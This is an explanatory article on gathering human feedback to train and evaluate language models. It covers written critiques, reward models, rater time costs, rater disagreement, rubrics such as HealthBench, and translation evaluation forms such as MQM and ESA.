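GPT-3's summaries beat the paid raters' own summaries 31.3% of the time after training on all 5,000 revisions, and 27.3% of the time after training on the unrevised summaries. These figures can't be compared with the 51% from 2022, because that was measured against the Reddit authors' summaries, which were weaker. Evaluators preferred the paid raters' summaries to the Reddit authors' 72% of the time.

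Comparisons did better than critiques in this experiment. Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on the 5,000 choices and used it to select the best of 64 summaries for each new post. This method beat every model trained on revisions or on human summaries. Generating 64 summaries takes much more computation each time the system is used, but the critiques took far more human time, at 182.5 seconds each against 61.5 for a choice. Using both kinds of feedback worked best. When the reward model was used to pick from 64 summaries by the model trained on revisions, the results matched the raters' own summaries, with a win rate of 50.8%.

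The method also needs a model that can follow a critique. In a simple test that involved removing specified words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 gave exactly the right result 38.5% of the time, and the next largest only 8.2%. CH-Wang and colleagues have since used a fairly small model to carry out their revisions, so the model size needed has fallen.

### Training a critic

Written critiques can help improve more than the answers they were written for, because a model that has learned from them can critique new answers without a rater. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected data to train such a model from more than 7,000 raters in over 80 countries. The raters wrote two to ten sentences about each answer, starting with a fixed phrase that said how helpful it was, from "not" to "perfectly", so each critique also contains a scalar rating. The final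 dataset has three critiques for each of 81,642 answers.

Other raters then edited some of the answers to follow the critiques. The researchers trained one model to write critiques and another to edit answers, and ran both on the output of existing models. On Arena Hard, the set of difficult prompts used to test the HelpSteer2 models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score rose from 62.4% to 74.8%. The score of a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, rose from 85.0% to 87.0%.

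Wang and colleagues trained a second editor on the same edits but without the critiques. Starting from the stronger model, it scored 84.5% on Arena Hard, against 86.4% for an editor trained the same way with critiques. But on AlpacaEval, which has much easier prompts, the editor without critiques scored higher, at 67.4% against 64.4%. The researchers conclude that critiques help with difficult tasks and not with simple ones. This makes sense, because a capable model can identify what is wrong with an answer to an easy question without a critique. But each Arena Hard score is uncertain by about 1.5 points, so the 1.9-point gap is only weak support for a benefit on difficult tasks.

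Human critiques seem to have taught the critic to do something the stronger model couldn't when simply told to criticise. The stronger model's critiques were four to five times as long and were often just requests for more detail, and editing with them left the Arena Hard score at 84.6%. Many of the trained critic's critiques described an answer without suggesting any improvement, so the researchers generated more and kept those containing words such as "however" and "lack". Raising the number of usable critiques from about two to 16 lifted the score from 87.0% to 89.0%.

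The full system, which used several drafts, many critiques and a reward model to select the result, reached 92.7%. In a human evaluation of 44 prompts, it improved the original answer in 16 cases and worsened it in seven. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

### Checking a reward model's reasons

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, are language models that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one, rather than outputting a number. Developers usually train them with a reward for picking the answer that raters preferred. Because there are only two options, a model can pick the right one for a bad reason, and training then reinforces the bad reason too.

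*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose correctly but give a flawed critique, by comparing their critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, and for one small reward model the figure was 44%. In mathematics, a right answer seldom came with invalid reasoning. The figures for critiques may be too high, because the test counts a critique as flawed if it doesn't match what the human raters wrote, even if it identifies a different but real fault.

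The human text does make critiques much easier to check. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, labelled 49 model critiques as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini got 49% of these labels right when it judged the critiques by itself, and 86% when it compared their main arguments with a human critique. The researchers then added a bonus to the training reward:

reward = 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer, and 1 + λ × match if it chooses the right one,

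where λ sets the size of the bonus, and the match is 1 if the critique is similar enough to the human one and 0 otherwise. Models trained with the bonus chose more accurately than models trained on the choice alone. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a model to predict the bonus for pairs without one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail. A strong language model turns each human critique into a list of points that a good critique should cover. The match is then

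2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m is the number of points the reward model's critique covers correctly, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong. Suppose the human critique of the moon landing answers has four points: A suits a child, A contains a false claim, B is accurate and B is too technical. A critique that overlooks the false claim but covers the rest scores 6/7, or 0.86. One that calls A completely accurate scores 6/8, or 0.75. When all of the reward model's attempts choose the wrong answer, it also receives the list and its own errors as hints for another attempt.

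Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had human critiques. A second model trained on those critiques wrote the lists for the rest. Li and colleagues report that their method outperformed competing training methods on seven benchmarks, but some of the gain may come from the strong language model that prepared the lists.

*RLBFF* (2025) converts critiques into yes-or-no judgments on named principles, each with the passage that supports it. For answer A, these might be "suitable for a child: yes" and "factually correct: no". A reward model can train on these judgments much as it does on other labels.

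All three projects use the critiques from HelpSteer3, whose creators collected them for a different purpose. Reuse spreads the effort of writing a critique across several projects, since later researchers can extract principles or lists of points that they couldn't recover from a simple choice. It also means that much of the recent evidence depends on one group of raters.

### How long it takes to give a reason

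In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed professional raters at Amazon as they gave reasons aloud. The study used two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, with 21 raters judging 100 items in each. Raters first chose the better of two replies or called them equal, while software recorded their mouse movements and clicks. Later they watched a replay of their actions and explained how they had understood the conversation, assessed the replies and reached a decision.

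Raters took 56 seconds on average to choose for harmlessness and 57 for helpfulness. Explaining the choice took a further 309 and 275 seconds, respectively. The ratio of explanation time to choice time is slightly inflated because the researchers removed idle pauses of more than 30 seconds from the choice times but used the length of the recording for the explanation times. Logging the raters' actions added no time.

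Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, found a smaller increase in time when raters gave a different kind of reason. The raters decided whether a film review was positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that supported the decision. Two of the raters were paid students and two were researchers. The times are in seconds per kilobyte of text, or roughly 170 words.

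| Rater | Verdict only | Verdict and highlights | Ratio | Phrases per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 15 | 24 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Second student | 7 | 30 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| First researcher | 9 | 17 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Second researcher | 25 | 61 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Zaidan and colleagues describe the extra time as small because three of the four raters took only about twice as long. The second student took more than four times as long, and even doubling the time is a lot for a developer with a fixed budget. For a review of typical length, the extra time ranged from about half a minute to nearly two and a half minutes.

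Highlighting takes less effort partly because raters do it as they read. They are already looking for evidence, so marking it adds only a little work. All four raters were faster when they gave the verdict and highlights together than when they did the two as separate tasks. In the Amazon study, by contrast, raters had to return to an item they had already finished and recall what they had been thinking.

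The form of the reason also matters, because raters have to compose a spoken or written reason, while a highlight uses words already on the page. The critiques of Reddit summaries averaged only about 15 words but took three minutes each, so raters must have spent most of that time reading and deciding what to say. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters tick reasons on a list and reported that this increased the time by only 9%, but the choice alone already took seven minutes. No study has given the same raters the same material and changed only the timing or the form, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

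Highlights carry less information than sentences. In four cases, one researcher highlighted a phrase as evidence that a review was positive, and the other highlighted part of the same phrase as evidence that it was negative. One such phrase was "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". A short comment would have shown which half of the phrase each researcher meant.

### What the reasons were worth

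To train on highlights, Zaidan and colleagues deleted a highlighted phrase from a review and required their classifier to be less confident about the shortened version than about the original. With 1,600 reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half the reviews gave 91.7%, so most of the benefit took only half the extra time. With 800 reviews, all highlighted, accuracy was 89.3%, slightly above the 88.5% from 1,600 without highlights. If highlighting doubles the time per review, these two sets would take about equally long to annotate, which suggests that highlighting was at least as good a use of time as labeling more reviews. However, the classifier used only which words appeared in a review, and a modern language model may need less help to find the relevant ones.

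The spoken reasons collected at Amazon produced a smaller gain and took much more effort. Researchers there showed language models up to eight of a rater's past judgments and asked them to predict that rater's other choices. Adding the reasons raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. Adding logs of mouse movements and clicks, which took no extra effort to collect, lowered accuracy to 45.7% and 49.2%, respectively.

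A rater could make about five more choices in the time it takes to explain one. Going from one example to four raised accuracy by 5.6 points for harmlessness and 2.8 for helpfulness, but going from four to eight added almost nothing. Reasons may therefore be useful mainly once a few plain judgments are available. Averaged over all settings, the method was also not statistically better than always guessing the rater's most frequent answer. The task was to imitate individual people, so the result provides little evidence of how useful the same reasons would be for training a general reward model.

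Asking raters for reasons could also improve their choices, even if no model is trained on those reasons. HelpSteer2-Preference, for instance, collected written justifications but didn't train its reward models on them. Raters who have to explain themselves are plausibly more careful, but none of these studies measured this. He and colleagues deliberately collected reasons after the choice so as not to influence it, which also ruled out any such benefit. They caution that an explanation given afterwards may be partly a rationalisation.

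### Having raters edit the answer

A developer can also ask raters to fix the answer. The developer can then train a model on the edited answer without having to interpret it, either as an example to imitate or as the preferred answer in a pair with the original. But the rater has to be able to produce a correct answer, whereas a critic only has to recognise what is wrong. An edit also gives the model no indication of which changes mattered and which were matters of taste.

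The closest measurement of the time difference comes from the Reddit experiment, where raters took 195.5 seconds to write a summary from scratch, only 7% longer than they took to write a critique. The summaries were limited to 48 tokens, or about 35 words. For answers of several hundred words, writing or editing would probably take much longer than critiquing.

The raters' summaries were also better than the model's revisions, fixing the main fault 74.0% of the time against 57.4%. Yet training on the raters' summaries gave a win rate of 28.9%, against 31.3% for the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3 was better at imitating the revisions. After training on 1,000 examples of either kind, it predicted new revisions more accurately than new human summaries. The gap in win rates is small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign that the raters' better writing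 produced a better model.

In HelpSteer3, some raters wrote critiques and others edited the answers. Early on, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they disliked. Their edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the critiques lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting text is easier than writing it. They sent the faulty edits back for rework, then used the bad and good versions as training pairs. They also excluded answers that most raters had called perfect or not helpful at all, because the first kind needed no editing and the second needed a complete rewrite.

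### Differences between writers

Critiques vary more between raters than choices do, because each writer decides what to mention and how much to say. The two experiments on Reddit summaries suggest how much this can affect training. In 2022, 100 critiques by the researchers were enough for the trained model to outperform the one that had written the original summaries, but in 2023, 100 critiques by paid raters were not enough. Scheurer and colleagues think the difference in the critiques may be a significant cause. The researchers had often described what the revision should contain, while the 31 raters wrote in many different ways. Choosing the revision most similar to the critique had worked in 2022, but in 2023 it did no better than choosing at random.

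Screening helps with critics who misjudge an answer. For HelpSteer3, three to five people criticised each answer, and the researchers kept the three whose helpfulness ratings were closest, because they had noticed that a rater who disagreed with four others was usually wrong. This filter uses only the rating at the start of each critique, so it can't remove a rater who judged the answer correctly but gave a poor reason. The remaining critics often found different faults even when their ratings were similar, which is a reason to pay for three critiques of the same answer instead of one.

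## What happens when the task does not say what "better" means?

A critique may show which standard a rater applied, but most tasks record only the rater's judgment. Suppose a new baker asks a model to convert 350°F to Celsius and gets two answers.

- Answer C: "177."
- Answer D: "How lovely that you're taking up baking! Set your oven to 200°C and have fun."

C is correct but curt. D is friendly, but the temperature it gives is 23 degrees too high. As with the two answers about the moon landing, raters have to decide for themselves which quality matters more. If 60% go by accuracy and 40% by friendliness, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores C 0.41 higher than D. If the next team of raters has the opposite mix, it scores D 0.41 higher, even though no rater has changed their mind.

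Averaging can also produce a trade-off that no rater would accept. Suppose 60% of raters care only about accuracy, 40% care only about friendliness, and raters choose at random when two answers are equal on the quality they care about. If two answers differ only in accuracy, the correct one wins 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. If they differ only in friendliness, the friendlier one wins 70% of the time, for a gap of 0.85. A reward model that adds up these effects gives accuracy about 1.6 times as much weight as friendliness, but no rater would give up any of the quality they care about for the other. If the language model then finds a second way to be friendly that adds another 0.85, a friendly answer that gives the wrong temperature outscores the correct one by 1.70 to 1.39, even though 60% of raters would still reject it.

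Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking raters to judge the same item twice wouldn't expose these differences, because each rater can be consistent while measuring something different. To detect them, a developer has to interview raters about how they read the question, or test statistically whether the same items work differently for different groups.

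### Where disagreement comes from

Sometimes the user's prompt doesn't specify what would make one answer better than another. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined answers on which raters disagreed and sorted the causes into four broad classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and rater errors. If a user asks for a story without specifying its length, two raters may prefer different lengths and each be right about what some users would want. Better instructions can give raters a rule for such cases, but raters still won't know what the user had in mind. The paper concludes that most of the disagreements were not simple noise, and that standard reward models fail to distinguish pairs of answers on which raters agree from pairs on which they are split.

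Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effects of the item, the rater and the task. They gave 33 computer science students 720 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic. Two students judged each pair, once by rating the answers separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better answer and saying how much better it was. The researchers asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. The experiment therefore shows how much people disagree when quality is undefined, but not how much a definition would help.

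The two students agreed only moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.40 when they chose directly and 0.38 when the researchers derived the choice from their ratings. The kappa between one student's answers in the two formats was 0.50. So a student's verdict on the same item changed between formats nearly as often as the two students disagreed with each other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether the same items were ambiguous for both ratings and preferences. They called an item ambiguous if the students' answers were three or four points apart, which happened in about 10% of cases for ratings and 13% for preferences. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, on a scale where identical sets would score 1 and unrelated sets between 0.11 and 0.15. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every format.

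Because the same two students judged each item in both formats, a lasting difference in what they meant by quality should have shown up in both. The low overlap therefore suggests that many of the large disagreements had another cause. It doesn't show that the format was the cause, because nobody judged an item twice in the same format. In the translation experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues, students were only moderately consistent when they repeated a task. That experiment used a different measure and different material, but ordinary inconsistency could explain much of what Dsouza and Kovatchev found.

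Replacing human raters with language models raises agreement but does not settle what "better" means. Dsouza and Kovatchev derived labels from several small models, based on which answer was more predictable to each model. Most pairs of models they compared had a kappa above 0.8. But the models and the students disagreed among themselves on almost entirely different items, and the models' labels matched the students' only moderately.

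### One standard or many opinions

An open criterion may or may not be a fault, depending on the developer's aim. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of task. In a prescriptive task, raters apply one stated standard, whatever they think of it. In a descriptive task, they give their own views, and the developer treats the variety as part of the result. If a developer wants a model to follow a written policy, raters who substitute their own criteria spoil the data. But a detailed definition would hide differences in what people like, which is a problem if the developer wants to learn about them.

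Röttger and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 social media posts as hateful or not. Kappa was about 0.2 in the group asked for personal opinions and nearly 0.8 in the group told to apply detailed guidelines. The third group received the same question as the second but only a short definition of hate speech, and it agreed no better than the first. Raters therefore needed to know how the standard applied to doubtful cases, not just that there was one.

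Raters can agree closely when they apply a definition, even if it doesn't match what people mean by the word. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell how a research team classified television programmes by how violent they were. The team defined its categories tightly and got high agreement, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

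Kraus and Kroll recommend matching the instructions to the kind of judgment. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on the rater's own experience, and Kraus and Kroll would rather rely on people's ordinary understanding of the word than try to define it exhaustively. For the many tasks in between, they suggest running a small pilot, then checking whether clearer instructions remove the disagreements.

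*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents the Community Alignment dataset, a large example of descriptive collection. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose their favourite of four answers and explained the choice in 44% of cases. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion divides on a single prompt.

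Asking raters an open question reveals little about their preferences if the answers they compare are too alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss, where some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, raters can't express a preference for a religious one. In a survey of 15,000 people, the researchers found wide differences in such values within every country. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. When they asked the model for four answers that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

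That change also helped models learn. With the usual answers, training a model towards a particular set of values barely moved its win rate from 50%, while models fine-tuned with the more varied answers won about 70 to 90% of comparisons. A language model made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the answers, not how well it would learn from people.

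Descriptive data cost more per prompt because measuring a distribution of opinion takes many raters. Even with ten, the estimate of an even split between two answers has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The developer also has to preserve the differences of opinion during training, for example by modelling individuals or groups separately. Training one reward model on all the choices would average them again, as in the baking example.

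### Answers that express no settled preference

Both aims assume that raters have something to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that sometimes they don't. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, and Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, a person forms a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. That view carries some information, but a different wording might have produced another. The researchers also describe errors caused by the task itself, as well as genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and across wordings.

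Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model answers out of 100. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores differed by at least 15 points even though the model, prompt and answer were the same. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot.

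Those proportions are weak evidence about feedback in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases and classified them partly by whether they themselves could imagine anyone having a preference. Under that rule, any inconsistent score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude almost by definition. Raters in PRISM also saw several models' answers together at the start of a conversation, so they might reasonably have scored a plain greeting lower when it appeared next to a better one.

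The paper's figures on how often scores are inconsistent are also hard to interpret. It reports inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM (19.9%), but an appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9%) at the same similarity threshold. In more than half of the 136 pairs, the answers differed, so the scores may have differed because one answer was better.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts treated as equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two requests to disable a nuclear reactor's safeguards, the average rating was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other. A systematic shift of 15 points is harder to attribute to carelessness, but the evidence comes from very few prompts, and only one researcher decided which were equivalent.

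Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms raters into two halves by consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix lists 17 reversals when only consistent raters are included and 11 when only inconsistent raters are. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 reversals would be 11%, and only the combined total of 28 comes close to 18.6%.

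The measure of consistency is a larger problem. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A rater who gives a mild self-harm prompt 20 and a severe one 90 therefore looks less consistent than one who gives both 95. That could explain why "consistent" raters were stricter, even if their opinions were no more settled than other raters'. The paper leaves open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model.

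Ghafouri and colleagues advise leaving out greetings and similar items, or asking only whether the answer is acceptable. This is sensible, but they report no test of the advice, and a forced yes or no can still record an opinion the rater doesn't have. They note that adding "I don't know" to a survey can shift its results dramatically, and offering that choice might suit these items better. When an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they suggest asking about each quality separately or telling raters which takes priority, such as accuracy over fluency.

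Having raters judge some items twice is a cheap way to find out which kinds of item produce unstable answers. In one example, five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250. This wouldn't catch raters who consistently misread the criterion.

### Asking about one rule at a time

Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model described by Glaese and colleagues in 2022, is an early example of replacing a vague standard with specific questions. The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. Raters tried to lead the model into breaking a particular rule and then judged whether it had. Other raters still chose the answers they preferred, so the researchers trained Sparrow on separate judgments of general quality and rule-breaking. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break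 a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

Separate questions also let the developer see which rule caused a rejection, but covering more rules takes more questions. If checking one rule takes ten seconds, checking all 23 adds nearly four minutes to every answer. Asking about only one or two rules per task keeps the task short but leaves the other rules unchecked for that answer.

Yes-or-no questions on named criteria can be easier to agree on than comparisons. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked five people to pass or fail single generated videos on criteria such as physical plausibility, and also to compare videos in pairs. Raw agreement was 77.3% for the single verdicts and 54.7% for the comparisons, though the gap in kappa was smaller, at 0.49 against 0.35. Two videos of similar quality may both pass, which spares raters the close calls that make comparisons difficult, but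 the verdicts then don't show which video is better.

Lian and colleagues cite agreement of about 89% for VisionReward, another project on images and video that used a yes-or-no checklist. How far that figure exceeds chance depends heavily on how often the answer is yes. Agreement of 89% gives a kappa of 0.78 if yes and no are equally common, but only 0.39 if raters say yes 90% of the time.

### Writing the criteria once

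A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, uses 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. Because the criteria record the physicians' judgment, the developer can score a new model's answers without asking the physicians again.

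Writing a rubric moves human effort from judging each answer to setting criteria for each prompt. Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to write a rubric and four minutes to compare two answers. The rubric takes as long as five comparisons, but a language model can then apply it to every answer that training produces for that prompt. If people had to check each criterion themselves, a long rubric would take more time per answer than a simple choice. Rubrics therefore save time only if the automatic checker is reliable and the same prompt is used many times.

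Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give a simple formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

rubric score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where w is the weight of a criterion and v is 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. For the baker's question, a rubric might give the correct temperature a weight of 5 and a friendly tone a weight of 2. Answer C scores 5/7, or 0.71, and answer D scores 2/7, or 0.29. The trade-off between accuracy and warmth is now a decision that somebody made and can defend, instead of a result of who happened to be rating.

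Training on rubrics became common in 2025. Gunjal and colleagues reported in *Rubrics as Rewards* that training on rubrics gave better results on HealthBench than training on a single overall score from a language model. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a rubric for each of about 13,000 prompts before training. A smaller model checked each answer against the rubric's criteria and also gave it an overall score, while programs checked requirements such as length. Training four models on the combined reward raised their averages over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Because GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, these results don't show what experts would add to them.

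To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately with different rewards, keeping the prompts and settings the same. Its score on WritingBench, a writing test, rose from 50.4 to 53.2 with the overall score alone, to 57.9 with the rubric alone and to 59.3 with everything combined. WritingBench scores answers against criteria written for each prompt, which may favour a model trained on rubrics.

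A conventional reward model, trained on preferences, reached 58.7 on the same test, so rubrics had little or no advantage there. But on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the model's score fell by 1.0 point with the conventional reward model and rose by 7.6 with the rubric alone. Rubrics seem to help most when the prompt already contains requirements that a rubric can list.

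The main risk is that a rubric leaves out something important. If the baker's rubric covers only temperature and tone, an answer that cheerfully gives 177°C gets full marks even if it also claims that flour never needs measuring, and training does nothing to discourage such claims. Weng and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark for reward models, are consistent with this concern. The table gives percentage scores, all with the same language model as judge.

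| Reward | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 69.4 | 54.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Overall score only | 76.8 | 61.8 | 90.5 | 80.0 |
| Both | 79.7 | 68.3 | 92.2 | 84.7 |
| Both, with program checks | 79.5 | 71.0 | 92.2 | 85.1 |

The rubric alone did worse than an overall impression, most clearly on factual accuracy, precise instructions and safety. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics from the prompts without seeing any answers, so it couldn't anticipate every false claim. Judging each criterion separately may also have contributed, because it can miss how the parts of an answer fit together.

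Adding an overall score captures some of what the rubric misses and makes the rubric's quality matter less. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open model as the rubric writer, the result fell by 2.0 points with the rubric alone but by only 0.6 with the full reward. But part of the reward then depends again on an unstated idea of quality, this time the language model's.

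## When does a task ask for more than raters can give?

Weng and colleagues could use long rubrics because a language model did the checking. A person who has to answer twenty questions about every output may answer some of them badly. The clearest evidence on the effects of asking for less detail comes from machine translation, where researchers have spent years refining the forms that human judges fill in. They collect these judgments to find the best translation system, not to train one, so their results show how well people can answer detailed questions but not how much a model could learn from the answers.

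### Leaving out the types of error

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, is the standard form for expert evaluation of translations. The rater marks every error, assigns it a type from a fixed list, such as terminology or style, and calls it major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a score:

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors).

A passage with one major and two minor errors scores −7. The formula only counts errors, so a passage twice as long with the same error rate gets double the penalty.

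Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a shorter form, ESA. Raters still mark errors as major or minor, but they don't classify them by type. They then score the whole passage from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. One rater judged a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that used the verb for entering data. The wrong verb also made the auxiliary verb wrong, so the rater marked a single mistake in two places and gave the sentence 70. The MQM formula would have counted two errors.

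The researchers tested both forms on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator. Ten experienced MQM raters used the full form, and two separate groups, one of eight bilingual people and one of ten translators, used ESA. A rater's median time per passage averaged 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM, a reported saving of 32%. Pooling everyone's times gives 29 seconds for ESA and 38 for MQM, a saving of 23%. The MQM experts also earned twice the ESA raters' hourly wage, so an ESA judgment cost roughly a third as much as an MQM one, based on the first pair of times.

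ESA, the shorter form, ranked the systems as well as MQM did. Kocmi and colleagues used an earlier set of MQM judgments, by a different group of experts, as the reference. ESA and the new MQM judgments each ordered 74 of the 78 pairs of systems the same way as the reference. This is a good result for ESA, because a reference made with MQM should favour MQM.

Agreement between raters was also mostly better with ESA. The two correlations in the table compare scores for the same passages. Kendall's measures how similarly the scores rank the passages, and Pearson's measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. The last row shows how often a rater marked an error in a passage where the other set of judgments had one.

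| | Same raters, two months later: ESA | MQM | Different raters: ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's correlation | 0.149 | 0.207 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.403 | 0.189 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Also marked an error | 69.6% | 61.9% | 66.6% | 40.1% |

Kocmi and colleagues state that ESA scored higher than MQM throughout, but their figures show a lower Kendall correlation for ESA when the same raters repeated the task. Oddly, ESA raters also agreed more with other raters than with their own earlier ratings, which suggests that these figures are noisy. The comparison between different raters puts MQM at a disadvantage, because its two groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. The earlier MQM group marked 3.37 errors per passage and the new one only 0.53. That gap is far larger than any difference between ESA and MQM, so the choice of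 raters probably mattered more than the form.

The overall score proved important to ESA. When the researchers ignored it and applied the MQM formula to the ESA marks, the ranking of systems got worse, and the correlation with the reference for individual passages fell from 0.227 to 0.170 in one group and from 0.250 to 0.236 in the other. Scores that raters gave without marking any errors reached a correlation of 0.209, but they ranked whole systems clearly less well.

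To check the raters' attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters marked the nonsense in only 56% of cases, against 76% for MQM raters. Yet ESA raters scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% under the MQM formula. Some raters evidently noticed the damage and lowered their scores without marking it, which helps explain why marks alone weren't enough. Missing marks could matter a great deal in training, because a method like that of Wu and colleagues treats any unmarked sentence as correct.

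In any case, raters could not label error types very reliably. When the MQM raters repeated their work, only 29% of marks overlapped with an earlier mark, 19% overlapped and had the same type, and 17% overlapped and had the same severity. Severity therefore seems no easier to repeat than type, even though it has only two levels. Where marks overlapped, severity matched about 58% of the time, and if two thirds of errors are minor, it would match 56% of the time by chance. If a formula counts a major error five times as heavily as a minor one, this inconsistency will cause large differences in the score.

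The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing detail, because ESA adds a score as well as removing the error types, and different people used each form. It does show that developers can rank systems without error types. A developer who wants to know what kinds of mistakes a system makes still needs them, though someone could classify the marked errors later.

### Marking errors side by side

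Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, kept the raters the same and changed the task. The same three professional translators judged each Chinese-to-English or English-to-German translation in three ways. They marked errors with MQM in one translation at a time, did the same with two translations side by side, and compared two translations without marking errors. In the last task, they could rate one translation as better or much better, or the two as about the same.

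The researchers chose ten pairs of systems of similar quality, five for each language pair. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement on which translation was better. They also measured how often a rater who found the same error in two translations marked the same words in both. The last row of the table shows how many pairs of systems had a statistically significant difference (p below 0.05).

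| | MQM, one translation | MQM, side by side | Choice, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked alike, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
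| Pairs of systems separated, out of ten | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Agreement was lowest when raters saw one translation at a time. A rater may flag a clumsy phrase in one translation but overlook it in the next, and so wrongly score the second higher. The repetition is easy to see when the translations are side by side. Some of the rise in consistency may come from raters copying a mark from one translation to another, but that can't explain why consistency also rose by about 20 percentage points for translations they never saw together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations made raters more aware of errors in general. Practice may also have helped, since the raters did the single-translation task in 2023 and the other two in 2024.

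Marking errors did not lower agreement between raters when they saw both translations side by side. For English–German, agreement was clearly higher with marks than with a plain choice. The researchers think that raters making a plain choice have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, whereas marking errors makes the basis for the decision clearer. In both side-by-side tasks, raters agreed most on the shortest passages.

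When raters marked one Chinese–English translation at a time, they missed some accuracy errors that raters caught when comparing two versions. The plain choice recorded no errors, and it ranked one pair of systems in the opposite order from both other methods. That reversed difference was not statistically significant, and raters had called the two systems equal on 37% of the passages.

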